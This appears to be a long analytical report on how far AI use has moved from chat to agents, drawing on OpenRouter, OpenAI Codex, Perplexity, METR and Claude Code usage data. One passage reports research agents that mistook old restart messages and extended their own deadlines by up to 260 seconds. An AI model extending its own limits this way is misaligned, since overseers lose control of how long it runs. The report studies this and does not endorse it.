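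Many of OpenRouter's customers look for low prices. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and many providers compete to serve cheaply, handled 31% of its tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% a year later. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. In the week of 9 November 2026, tokens cost an average of 12 cents per million on agentic keys and 41 cents on human keys. Some of that difference comes from caching, but cheap models probably also attract long agent runs that users would shorten or skip at higher prices.

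A few heavy users or applications can also shift the totals. Aubakirova and colleagues note in the web version of their study that a rise in tool calls in May 2025 came largely from one sizable account. In *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter*, Willison (2025) describes a smaller example, a jump in a single model's traffic from his own tool, which he guessed was due to one person. Applications appear in such statistics only if they identify themselves in their requests, which is optional.

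These swings have grown with the platform. In early December 2026, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* listed one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, at 77.8 trillion tokens a week, down 28%. The drop of roughly 30 trillion tokens was more than five times the whole platform's weekly total a year earlier. A new price, the end of a free offer or one large customer moving elsewhere could cause a change of that size without people in general delegating less.

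Other services may be less exposed to single customers. In the records behind *CacheRoute*, about 4% of business accounts made 47% of the requests, but no single account made more than 0.3%. The busiest accounts could still shape the averages as a group, but none could produce a visible spike alone.

A router's own records can also be wrong. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), which proposes a way to audit such services, warns that a gateway may misreport how many tokens a model processed and may cut part of a long conversation's history without telling the customer. The paper describes these as risks of gateways in general, and they matter most for long agent sessions, which have more history to cut and more tokens to misreport.

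### Tool calls and human approval

A router's records contain almost nothing about human oversight, because approval happens in the harness. The router next receives a longer prompt with the result of the call, whether the command ran automatically or only after a person approved it. A person's refusal goes back to the model in the same way, so a refused command can look like a successful one in the records.

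The time between requests is weak evidence of how closely a person is supervising an agent. A median gap of 8.5 seconds leaves little time to read a proposed change to a program, which suggests that nobody examines most steps closely. But a person can approve a simple command in two seconds, and an unattended agent can wait ten minutes for a test to finish. OpenRouter warns that a person could be closely supervising an API key it classes as agentic. To measure supervision, a researcher would need records from the harness that show which actions required approval and how the person responded.

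## How much AI use has moved from chat to agents

Finding out whether people are moving from chat to agents requires records of how the same people use both. OpenAI has such records because it runs ChatGPT and Codex. Johnston and colleagues compared use of the two products over the 28 days to 11 June 2026. They sorted the requests with automated classifiers instead of reading them.

### Codex's share of users and tokens

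The study separates individuals on personal plans, people on Business and Enterprise plans, and OpenAI's own staff.

| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens | Codex tokens per Codex user, relative to ChatGPT tokens per active user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% | At least 20 times |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% | About 10 times |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% | About 500 times |

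The last column can be calculated from the other two. In organisations, Codex generated about 1.7 tokens for every ChatGPT token, and roughly a sixth of active users accounted for all of the Codex tokens. The average Codex user therefore generated about ten times as many tokens in Codex as the average active user did in ChatGPT.

Part of that gap exists because an agent produces more output per task than a chatbot does. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) acknowledges that Codex's share of tokens depends on both how often people use it and how much output its tasks produce. The table below roughly converts that token share into a share of tasks, assuming that a Codex task generates as much output as a chat task, ten times as much, or 100 times as much.

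| Output of a Codex task relative to a chat task (assumed) | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 times | 2% | 15% | 98% |
| 100 times | 0.2% | 2% | 83% |

Even if a Codex task generates 100 times the output of a chat task, OpenAI's staff still used Codex for most of their tasks. But if a Codex task generates more than about 1.7 times the output of a chat task, which seems very likely, people in organisations still took most of their tasks to ChatGPT in June.

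Product shares are also only an approximate measure of delegation, because some Codex use is plain conversation and some ChatGPT use goes beyond it. The study covers only OpenAI's products, so it counts a programmer who delegates to Claude Code all day and occasionally asks ChatGPT a question as a pure chat user. It also counts someone who chats with Claude and writes code with Codex as a pure agent user. These errors could make the organisational figures too high or too low. They probably matter less for OpenAI's staff, who have unlimited use of the company's own tools.

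### The average engineer and engineers as a group

Johnston and colleagues also have good data on job titles for some organisations. The average engineer in these organisations generated 26.8% of their output tokens on Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of all engineers' output tokens combined.

The first figure averages the engineers' individual shares, including zeros for those who used only ChatGPT, while the second pools everyone's tokens. A simplified example roughly reproduces both figures. If 27 of 100 engineers use only Codex and the other 73 use only ChatGPT, the average share is 27%. If each Codex user also generates 20 times as many tokens as each ChatGPT user, Codex accounts for 540 of every 613 tokens, or 88%. Real engineers often use both products, but Johnston and colleagues also attribute the low average mainly to how few people use Codex at all.

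Legal staff show the same pattern at a much lower level. Codex generated 1.9% of the average legal user's tokens but 17.6% of the group's total. Both figures would result if 19 of every 1,000 legal users used only Codex, the rest used only ChatGPT, and each Codex user generated 11 times as many tokens as each ChatGPT user.

Measured by the average, most of the shift from chat to agents had not happened by June, even among engineers, although their average had quintupled since the start of the year. Readers can easily mistake the group figure, "88% of engineers' AI output comes from agents", for a statement about most engineers.

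### How quickly OpenAI's staff switched

The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, equivalent to doubling about every nine weeks at a steady rate. This shows how quickly people adopted an agent, but they may have kept chatting as much as before. The best evidence on switching comes from OpenAI's own staff, the only one of the three groups that has nearly completed the shift from chat to agents.

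Roughly 40% of OpenAI employees used Codex in August 2025, and nearly 98% did by June 2026, according to The Next Web. But OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that Codex accounted for less than 10% of the average worker's tokens through August 2025, so many people had tried the agent months before they relied on it. At outside organisations, 17.3% of users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, and these organisations may have a long period of occasional use ahead.

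Engineers at OpenAI moved to Codex first. The average engineer was generating most of their tokens on Codex by December 2025 and 99% of them by June 2026. Legal and recruiting staff barely used Codex in January, but its share of their tokens rose to about 20% by early April and then to about 75% within a month. If their ChatGPT use stayed constant, the rise from 20% to 75% required their Codex output to grow about twelvefold.

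During those months, OpenAI was running training sessions and collecting regular feedback to get its staff to adopt Codex. Staff also had no usage limits, knew the models well and could ask the colleagues who had built the product for help. The jump in April shows that non-technical departments can switch very quickly under those conditions. It is poor evidence for how fast hospitals or banks would switch, because they have to pay for each user and decide which files an agent may open.

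OpenAI presents its own experience as a picture of the future of work. Johnston and colleagues caution that the company is not representative, though they note that its pattern of use in the second half of 2025 looked much like that of outside organisations in mid-2026. This resemblance doesn't establish that other organisations will follow the same path, or at the same speed.

Even within OpenAI, ChatGPT's share of output can fall without people chatting less. In June 2026, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens across ChatGPT and Codex as in November 2025. The average lawyer generated more than 85% of their tokens on Codex, leaving up to 15% for ChatGPT. Fifteen percent of 13 is nearly 2, so lawyers could have been getting almost twice as much output from ChatGPT as they had from both products together in November. Their ChatGPT output fell only if Codex's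 share was above about 92%.

By the same calculation, engineers' chat output roughly halved. Their median output rose 27-fold, so the 1% that still came from chat equals 0.27 of their November total. ChatGPT had produced about half of that total. These estimates are rough because they combine medians with averages, but they suggest that agents took over work from chat among engineers and may mostly have added to it among lawyers.

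### Growth in other jobs

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published in August 2026, reported that Codex produced 64% of enterprise customers' output tokens in June. This is close to the earlier study's 63.3% but does not independently confirm it, because both figures come from OpenAI's records of largely the same customers. The report also adds data on growth by job function.

| Function | Growth in weekly enterprise Codex users since February 2026 |
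|---|---|
| Legal | 108 times |
| Sales | 41 times |
| Recruiting | 41 times |
| Marketing | 26 times |
| Engineering | 5 times |

The job functions with the largest growth multiples started with almost no users. If Codex spread from 3 to 324 of 10,000 lawyers and from 600 to 3,000 of 10,000 engineers, legal use would have grown 108-fold and engineering use only fivefold, yet engineering would have gained more than seven times as many users. These counts also rise when new corporate customers sign up, even if nobody at existing customers changes how they work.

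OpenAI reports even larger growth among people who use Codex mainly for something other than software development. Between August 2025 and June 2026, their number rose 137-fold on personal plans and 189-fold in organisations, but only 12-fold among OpenAI's staff, who started from a higher level. Johnston and colleagues label people by their most common type of request in the 30 days before 11 June 2026, then trace their use back to August. Anyone who tried Codex in August and had given it up by May would apparently have no label, and leaving them out would make the starting number too small and the growth too large.

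Developers were still the largest group of Codex users in June. According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), knowledge workers made up about 20% of the more than 5 million people who used Codex each week, but their number was growing over three times as fast as the number of developers.

It is also unclear whether newcomers to agents moved their old chat tasks to them. OpenAI classified more than 10 million enterprise messages and found that writing was still the most common use of ChatGPT, while coding and "system or agent operations" made up nearly 75% of messages to agents. System or agent operations accounted for 32% of agent messages in recruiting, and coding accounted for almost 60% in design. A recruiter may still draft job adverts in ChatGPT but use Codex to automate the transfer of candidates' details between systems, a job that might otherwise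 have gone to a programmer.

OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, told Semafor that businesses were embracing AI for work "that's more doing rather than asking" (*The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards*). The enterprise data support the claim that businesses are doing more with AI, but the data are much weaker evidence that people are asking less.

### Evidence from Perplexity's browser agent

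The Next Web objects that every statistic in the Codex study comes from OpenAI, which profits when more people use Codex. The paper also names universities, but all six researchers have an OpenAI affiliation, and two of the academics worked on it as paid contractors. Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis without OpenAI's records.

OpenAI seems more likely to have emphasised some figures over others than to have invented them, since a company that wanted only to promote Codex would probably not have published a figure of under 1% for individual users. The August summary leads with the 64% share of tokens, whereas the share of organisational users who had used Codex, 17.3%, appears in the June paper. OpenRouter, which does not sell Codex, found a similar difference in its own traffic, where agentic keys accounted for most of the tokens but a minority of the requests. The evidence that a minority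 of use generates most of the tokens therefore does not come only from OpenAI.

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has published a comparable study of a very different product, its Comet web browser, which has a built-in agent. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of millions of Comet queries made between 9 July and 22 October 2025. Five of the six researchers worked for Perplexity, so this too is a company studying its own product.

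Under the study's definition, a query counts as agentic only if the agent takes control of the browser or acts in another application, for instance by sending an email. This is stricter than counting tool calls, because it excludes web searches and code execution on the grounds that they only exchange information with the outside world. A person counts as an "adopter" after one agentic query.

Perplexity opened Comet to different groups at different times, and the earliest groups used the agent most.

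| Date of access | Share of Comet users | Share of agent adopters | Share of agentic queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2025 | 4.3% | 7.7% | 18.9% |
| 13 August 2025 | 28.3% | 38.1% | 48.5% |
| 2 October 2025 | 67.4% | 54.2% | 32.7% |

Yang and colleagues calculate that the average user in the July group was twice as likely to adopt the agent as one in the October group, and made nine times as many agentic queries. Much of that difference could come from the July group having 15 weeks to make queries, compared with three for the October group. If everyone began on the first day they could, July users made fewer than twice as many agentic queries per day. July users were also mostly subscribers to a $200-a-month plan or people Perplexity had chosen from a waiting list, so they were probably already keener than average.

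About half of all agentic queries came in the last three weeks of the study, after Comet became available to everyone. The number of Comet users was also growing quickly then, and the study reports relative rates for different groups instead of an overall adoption rate. Although the study is good evidence of who used the agent, it is therefore weak evidence of how far the average person had moved from chat.

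Within months, Comet's browser agent attracted a much more varied group of users than Codex. People in digital technology were the largest occupational group among Comet's agent users, at 28%, but they also made up 26% of all Comet users, so they were hardly more likely than others to try the agent. Marketing and sales staff were about 24% more likely than the average user to try it, and healthcare workers 18% less likely. Personal tasks accounted for 55% of agentic queries, work for 30% and education for 16%. Help with course exercises was the most common single task. Codex's origins as a coding tool seem to explain much of why programmers dominate its figures.

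Adoption was higher in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.85 between GDP per person and agent adopters per million people, both on logarithmic scales. This may not hold worldwide. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools developers build for agents, notes that most research covers US-based platforms and that there is little evidence on Chinese ones.

Yang and colleagues warn against reading their results as a measure of automation. Someone might give the agent part of a job and do the rest by hand, which is closer to collaboration, and Perplexity cannot see what that person does outside the browser. The same caution applies to Codex.

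### Consumer agents since the summer

On 9 July, soon after the June study, OpenAI moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work. It has since counted the two products' users together. 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, a Chinese news article, reports that their combined weekly users passed 8 million within days of the launch. By the end of September the number was over 35 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

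That is more than a fourfold increase in about 11 weeks, faster than the growth in the first half of the year. But opening a new tab in an app people already have takes much less commitment than installing a coding agent, so some of the 35 million may have tried it once and gone back to chat. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the company's total audience as 1.2 billion weekly users. If that total includes the 35 million, about 3% of OpenAI's weekly users used an agent product in a given week. The June figure of under 1% covered only Codex use on personal plans over four weeks, so the two shares cannot be compared exactly, but it appears that the share has grown and that chat still reaches far more people.

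Personal agents, which handle errands, are newer than office agents, and there is less evidence about them. Meta launched one called Muse in August. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, Associated Press). That is roughly one person in 40 in the two countries, which is fast growth for a product about two months old.

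The headline of Osmonbekov (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, describes people who set up accounts as people who used the product. Setting up an account doesn't show that someone delegated a task. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, so it will presumably have to count completed purchases. If Meta published those counts, they would measure delegation much better than the number of accounts does.

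Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, were at first available only on plans costing $100 a month or more. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI extended them to the $20 Plus plan, and to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that they are on by default for Enterprise customers. That will give a very large number of people access, but a default setting is little evidence of how many will delegate work to them.

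Cost had held back the wider release. The head of ChatGPT's consumer business told Fortune in November that Dots needed a lot of computing power, and OpenAI has since begun sending many of Dots' tasks to cheaper models. The company says one of these, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. Lower costs should let more people delegate more often, as seems to have happened on OpenRouter.

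OpenAI also says its newest models need fewer output tokens for demanding tasks, which will make later figures harder to compare with June's. If Codex had done the same delegated work with half as many tokens, and chat had stayed the same, Codex's share of output tokens in organisations would have been 46% instead of 63.3%.

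## How large and how long delegated tasks have become

Output tokens are a poor guide to how much work a person hands over at once. So researchers have also estimated how long the work would take a human, timed how long agents run, and counted how many agents one person runs at the same time.

### Estimated human time

Johnston and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, read a sample of Codex requests and estimate how many minutes of hands-on work each would take an experienced person without AI. They told the model to ignore waiting, approvals and the agent's own running time. The requests came from a random 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data.

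| Active individual users who sent at least one request of this size | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One hour or more | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| Eight hours or more | 2.1% | 25.6% |

These are shares of people, and one large request in a month is enough to count. The shares can therefore rise just because people use Codex more. If someone sends *n* requests a month and each has a probability *p* of being an hour or more, the chance of at least one is:

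1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, a person who sends 20 requests has a 33% chance of sending at least one that large, and a person who sends 60 has a 70% chance. Tripling the number of requests would therefore reproduce almost the whole rise in the one-hour row, even if the typical request stayed the same size.

More frequent use explains the eight-hour row much less well. In the same simple model, the one-hour row implies about 2.8 times as many requests, which would have raised the eight-hour share from 2.1% to only about 6%. Real users differ much more than this model assumes, but the gap between 6% and 25.6% is wide enough that very large requests probably did become more common.

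To check the estimates, Johnston and colleagues ran the same model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores. The model can evidently tell small tasks from large ones. Its estimates in hours are much less certain, because a self-contained puzzle has little in common with a day's work on a company's software. A constant bias in those estimates would change what the eight-hour line means, but it would not produce the growth.

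The estimate also describes the task a person requested, so a request for a complete online shop counts as large whether Codex builds it or fails. The first turn in a session is more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve work that would take a person over an hour. People therefore tend to delegate the bulk of a job first and then ask for narrower changes, which can make the rest of the session more collaborative.

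### Time per turn

Anthropic found that the median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds from autumn 2025 to early 2026.

The longest turns changed much more. In Anthropic's data, the 99.9th percentile of turn duration, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. A programmer who starts 50 turns every working day would see about one turn that long a month.

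The 99.9th percentile of turn length can double without affecting the median. In a set of 100,000 turns, only the 100 longest are above it, so it would rise sharply if a few hundred 20-minute runs became hour-long runs.

Rapid growth in the number of users also holds the median down. Newcomers tend to give an agent less freedom, so their short turns can offset longer ones from experienced users. The same effect could explain the decline after mid-January, since Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. If newcomers contributed half of all turns and none of those were long, the 99.9th percentile of all turns would be only the 99.8th percentile of established users' turns, so it would fall even if nobody had shortened a run. Anthropic also suggests that people returned to more tightly defined work after a holiday season of hobby projects. Percentiles for the whole user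 base can't separate these explanations, but following the same accounts over time would.

Turn time is also a weak measure of job size because a faster model finishes the same job sooner. Anthropic sells a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that generates text 2.5 times as fast, which would cut a 25-minute turn consisting entirely of writing to ten minutes. Splitting a job among several agents also shortens turns. Turn times could therefore stay the same even if people delegated larger jobs every month.

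Some newer evidence exists, but none of it properly continues Anthropic's series. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, describes a rebound in the longest turns when Opus 4.6 came out. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) observed people building web prototypes and making videos with agents, and reports a median wait of 76 seconds with an ordinary interface and 72 with an experimental one. These figures are close to Claude Code's median but come from only 119 waits. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code's usage records with data from GitHub, where programmers store code, so outsiders can now study turn length without Anthropic's help.

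*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes much longer runs, in which five research agents each worked for between 6.5 and 11.7 active hours before producing a draft paper. A person only supplied an access key and opened the terminal. The agents received no research advice and asked for no permissions. They sometimes stopped, mostly because they had hit usage limits, and a second agent restarted them with fixed messages. Anthropic's method would count each stop as the end of a turn, so the records would show several medium-length turns but not that the agent had worked all day without human intervention.

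In three of those five runs, the agent mistook an old restart message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Five experimental runs are also not evidence of how often people work this way.

### Daily runtime and parallel agents

A person can have agents running for much of the day even if each turn is short. Johnston and colleagues add up the time each person's Codex turns are active in a day, so two agents running side by side for an hour count as two hours. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee accumulated 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours a day, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock. Their total had grown by nearly 88% since 7 April.

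Runtime outside OpenAI is much lower, and the typical user runs Codex only occasionally. Even so, daily runtime at the 99th percentile grew by about 25% among people in organisations and about 50% among individuals. In a separate study, Anthropic reports that the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool, but heavy users pull up this average, and time spent with a tool is not the same as time an agent spends running.

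The runtime figures include some idle time. Johnston and colleagues remove gaps of more than 30 minutes, which usually mean the agent is paused or waiting for a person, but they keep shorter ones. An agent that waits 20 minutes for a reply could therefore count as working for that time.

The researchers measured parallel work by the largest number of agents each person had running at once during one week in June. They counted agents as running at once if their turns, in separate threads, overlapped for more than 30 seconds. The peak was one agent for 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of users in organisations, and two for most of the rest. Among OpenAI's staff, the peak was one for only 10.7% and five or more for 28.6%.

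A weekly peak is a generous measure, because someone who starts a second job about half a minute before the first one ends counts as running two agents, even if no other jobs overlap that week. But it can undercount agents too, because it counts threads, and a single thread in which one agent directs several others would probably count as one.

Johnston and colleagues contrast OpenAI's staff, who oversee teams of agents, with outside users, who they say still do most of the work themselves. The concurrency figures don't establish that outside users do most of the work, because a person who hands over one long job at a time and does something else until it is finished delegates heavily without ever running two agents at once.

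### Reusable instructions

Codex users can also save instructions as skills for work they expect to repeat. A skill is a folder with a file of written instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and reference material. It might hold a team's house style for charts or the steps for a monthly report. The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. At OpenAI, the share was 96.2%.

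The total includes skills that come with Codex, such as image generation, so a person who makes one picture in a week counts the same as a department that has written down its whole reporting process. Johnston and colleagues found that the growth came especially from plugins, installable bundles that often connect Codex to other software, and from custom skills that OpenAI did not distribute. Custom skills are the better sign of delegation because someone has explained a job once to avoid explaining it again.

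Skills also complicate the other measures. With a good skill, a person can start hours of work by typing "do the June report". GPT-5 mini is instructed to ignore copied helper text when it estimates a task's size, so it may underestimate the jobs that people have learned to delegate most fully.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known estimates of how large a task an AI system can complete come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gives a model a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks against the clock. It then fits a curve to predict how often the model succeeds as tasks get longer for people. In a simple form, the curve is:

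probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon and *b* equal to 1 would have an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task.

Time horizons are measured by how long tasks take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading them as the time an agent can run alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps and look up less. A model with a five-hour horizon could need 40 minutes or all night for a five-hour task, since the horizon depends only on how long people took and how often the model succeeded.

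| Measure | Whose time it is | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 | A skilled person's | Nearly 5 hours |
| Codex request size | An experienced person's, as a model estimates it | 8 hours or more at least once for 25.6% of individual users, May 2026 |
| Claude Code turn, 99.9th percentile | The agent's | About 42 minutes, early 2026 |
| Claude Code turn, median | The agent's | About 45 seconds |

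METR (2026) estimated in January that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks in its November update that would take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

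The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from about two hours to about eleven.

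Some doublings in task length are harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that the difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

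METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs and have clearer criteria for success, so METR recommends comparing its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would be quicker. METR has begun to test work that calls for more judgment, and models have done worse on it. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

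### Whether people could hand over more

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It compares METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code usage, where only about one turn in a thousand lasts 42 minutes or longer. Anthropic notes that the two measures are not directly comparable, but concludes that together they suggest such a gap.

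The difference in units could account for that whole gap. Five hours is about seven times 42 minutes, so if Claude works seven times as fast as a person, which fits METR's "several times faster", it completes a five-hour task in a 42-minute turn. The longest turns in Claude Code may already have been as large as the largest tasks Opus 4.5 could complete with a 50% success rate. Few people would leave a job unattended with a 50% chance of failure, and the horizon at an 80% success rate would be much shorter.

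Typical turns are far below the horizon. At the same speed, a 45-second turn does about five minutes of human work. But this is also weak evidence, because someone who wants a spelling mistake corrected has no five-hour task to delegate, so their short turn shows only that the job was small.

Anthropic also argues that if capability were the only cause, the longest turns should have jumped in length with each new model, but they lengthened smoothly across releases. This assumes that people notice at once what a new model can do, when they may take weeks to try bigger jobs on it. The rebound that Latent Space describes after Opus 4.6 also looks more like an effect of capability.

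The other argument that models have unused capability draws on Claude Code use by Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This shows that people could intervene less and still get better results. But the same changes would also be expected if users were giving models more independence as the models improved, in which case there may not be much unused capability.

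Requests to Codex allow a fairer comparison, because their size is also measured in human hours. In May 2026, a quarter of individual users asked at least once for work that would take a person eight hours or more, longer than the time horizon METR had estimated for Opus 4.5 the previous December. So some people were already asking for as much as models could reliably do, and probably more, even if most of their requests were small.

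Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that models have less unused capability than benchmarks imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI and Google figures on tasks their staff give to AI with METR-style horizons extrapolated from other test scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, and research at an AI company is unusually messy work. But if real tasks are even a few times harder for a model than METR's tasks of the same length, people who give agents little autonomy may be judging them correctly.

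An overhang remains plausible, especially for people who have never changed a default that makes them approve every action, and it may have grown since February. Suppose a model had a horizon of 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could reliably measure in May. At seven times human speed, it would spend about two and a quarter hours on a 16-hour task. Anthropic's 99.9th percentile would have to have more than tripled to match that, so an updated figure would be a useful test of whether practice has kept up.

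### The same request to a search engine and an agent

All these measures share the problem that people bring different tasks to agents than to chatbots. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) tried to hold the task constant. They used records from two Perplexity products: Search, which answers questions, and Computer, an agent launched in February 2026 that carries out whole projects. According to Fortune (2026), Computer runs in the cloud and at launch divided its work among 19 models from several companies.

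The researchers looked for people who had sent nearly the same opening request to both products. They converted each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They kept pairs that scored above 0.99, which gave them 10,000 pairs of sessions.

| Matched sessions | Search | Computer |
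|---|---|---|
| Average machine work per session | 33 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Median machine work per session | 14 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Sessions with a pause for the person's input | 0.8% | 38% |
| Sessions that the person stopped | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Queries followed by signs of dissatisfaction | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Modelled time to complete the task | 269 minutes | 36 minutes |

The runtime gap is large enough that most objections don't overturn it. One objection, as gmagazine points out, is that the researchers kept only Computer sessions that used an execution tool, such as running code or writing a file. Excluding sessions in which Computer simply answered a question makes the average longer. The 26-minute figure also covers a whole session, often with pauses, so it should not be compared with the length of a Claude Code turn.

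People were hardly more likely to stop a long Computer run than a short search. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang's summary of the study, interprets this as a sign of trust, but people may also have been doing something else during the long runs.

The time savings depend much more on assumptions. The researchers listed each step that Computer had carried out, apart from research, and estimated how long an experienced person would need to do it by hand. They did not time anyone doing the work with Search. They also assumed ten minutes of human oversight per Computer task, though this is the part of the job that matters most to anyone deciding whether to delegate. Those ten minutes plus the 26 minutes of machine work match the 36 minutes.

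Yang reports that Computer would save time until oversight took 24 times as long, or about four hours, and would still save time if the estimates of manual work were cut to a seventh. In the least favourable field, the limits were 11 times for oversight and a fifth for manual work. These margins are wide, so Computer very probably saves time on such tasks, but the 87% saving is better read as a rough order of magnitude, as Yang says of the study's estimates.

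PPC Land notes that three of the four researchers work for Perplexity, and that the measure of dissatisfaction relies on what people type next, so someone who accepts a polished report with a serious error counts as satisfied. PPC Land also cites a Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study that found agents worked much faster than people but with significant gaps in quality. Automation could slow people down by 17.7% once time spent checking the results was included.

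People who adopted Computer then made more Search queries a day than similar people who had not, which fits the earlier signs that agents often add to chat instead of replacing it. In a separate sample of 5,000 people, 23% of Computer queries involved a kind of activity the person had never tried in Search. The 269-minute estimate doesn't apply to those tasks, because the person might never have started them without an agent.

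## Who makes the decisions in a coding agent session

An agent can run for an hour on a person's detailed plan, or on one sentence that leaves nearly every choice to the model. Run times and task sizes can look the same in both cases. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) instead counts the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and works out who made them.

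### Planning and execution

A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and sorted them into planning and execution. Planning covers what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution covers which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. The model then credited each decision to the person or to Claude.

Suppose a librarian asks for a program that lists overdue books. The librarian decides that a book is overdue after 21 days, that the list should be a spreadsheet and that the program is finished once it reproduces last week's list. Claude makes the fourth planning decision, which is to leave out books that the library has recorded as lost. Claude also makes four execution decisions by choosing the programming language, the method for reading dates, the layout of the files and the test commands. The librarian makes the fifth by choosing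 the folder for the output. The librarian has made three of the four planning decisions (75%) and one of the five execution decisions (20%).

Real sessions were similar to this example. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. This fairly describes the average, though Claude still made about 30% of the planning decisions. The shares also don't measure how much each decision mattered. In the example, if half the overdue books are lost ones, Claude's single planning decision changes the list more than anything the librarian chose.

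The split also doesn't show when people made their decisions. A person can make most of the planning decisions in the first prompt and delegate the rest, or make the same decisions over ten prompts while collaborating. The typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Claude wrote about 2,400 words per turn.

Claude took fewer actions per turn when people kept more of the decisions. It took about eight when the person made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Even people who controlled the details seem to have given several instructions at once, since Claude still took about eight actions per turn.

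All these figures describe interactive sessions. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, which it says is a substantial share of activity. If a script starts Claude Code overnight, nobody is there to make decisions during the run, so people probably make a smaller share of the decisions across all Claude Code use.

### The change in kinds of work

The work itself changed a good deal over the seven months. Anthropic gave each session one label for its main purpose.

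| Main purpose of the session | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it | 14% | 21% |
| Analysing data and writing documents | about 10% | about 20% |

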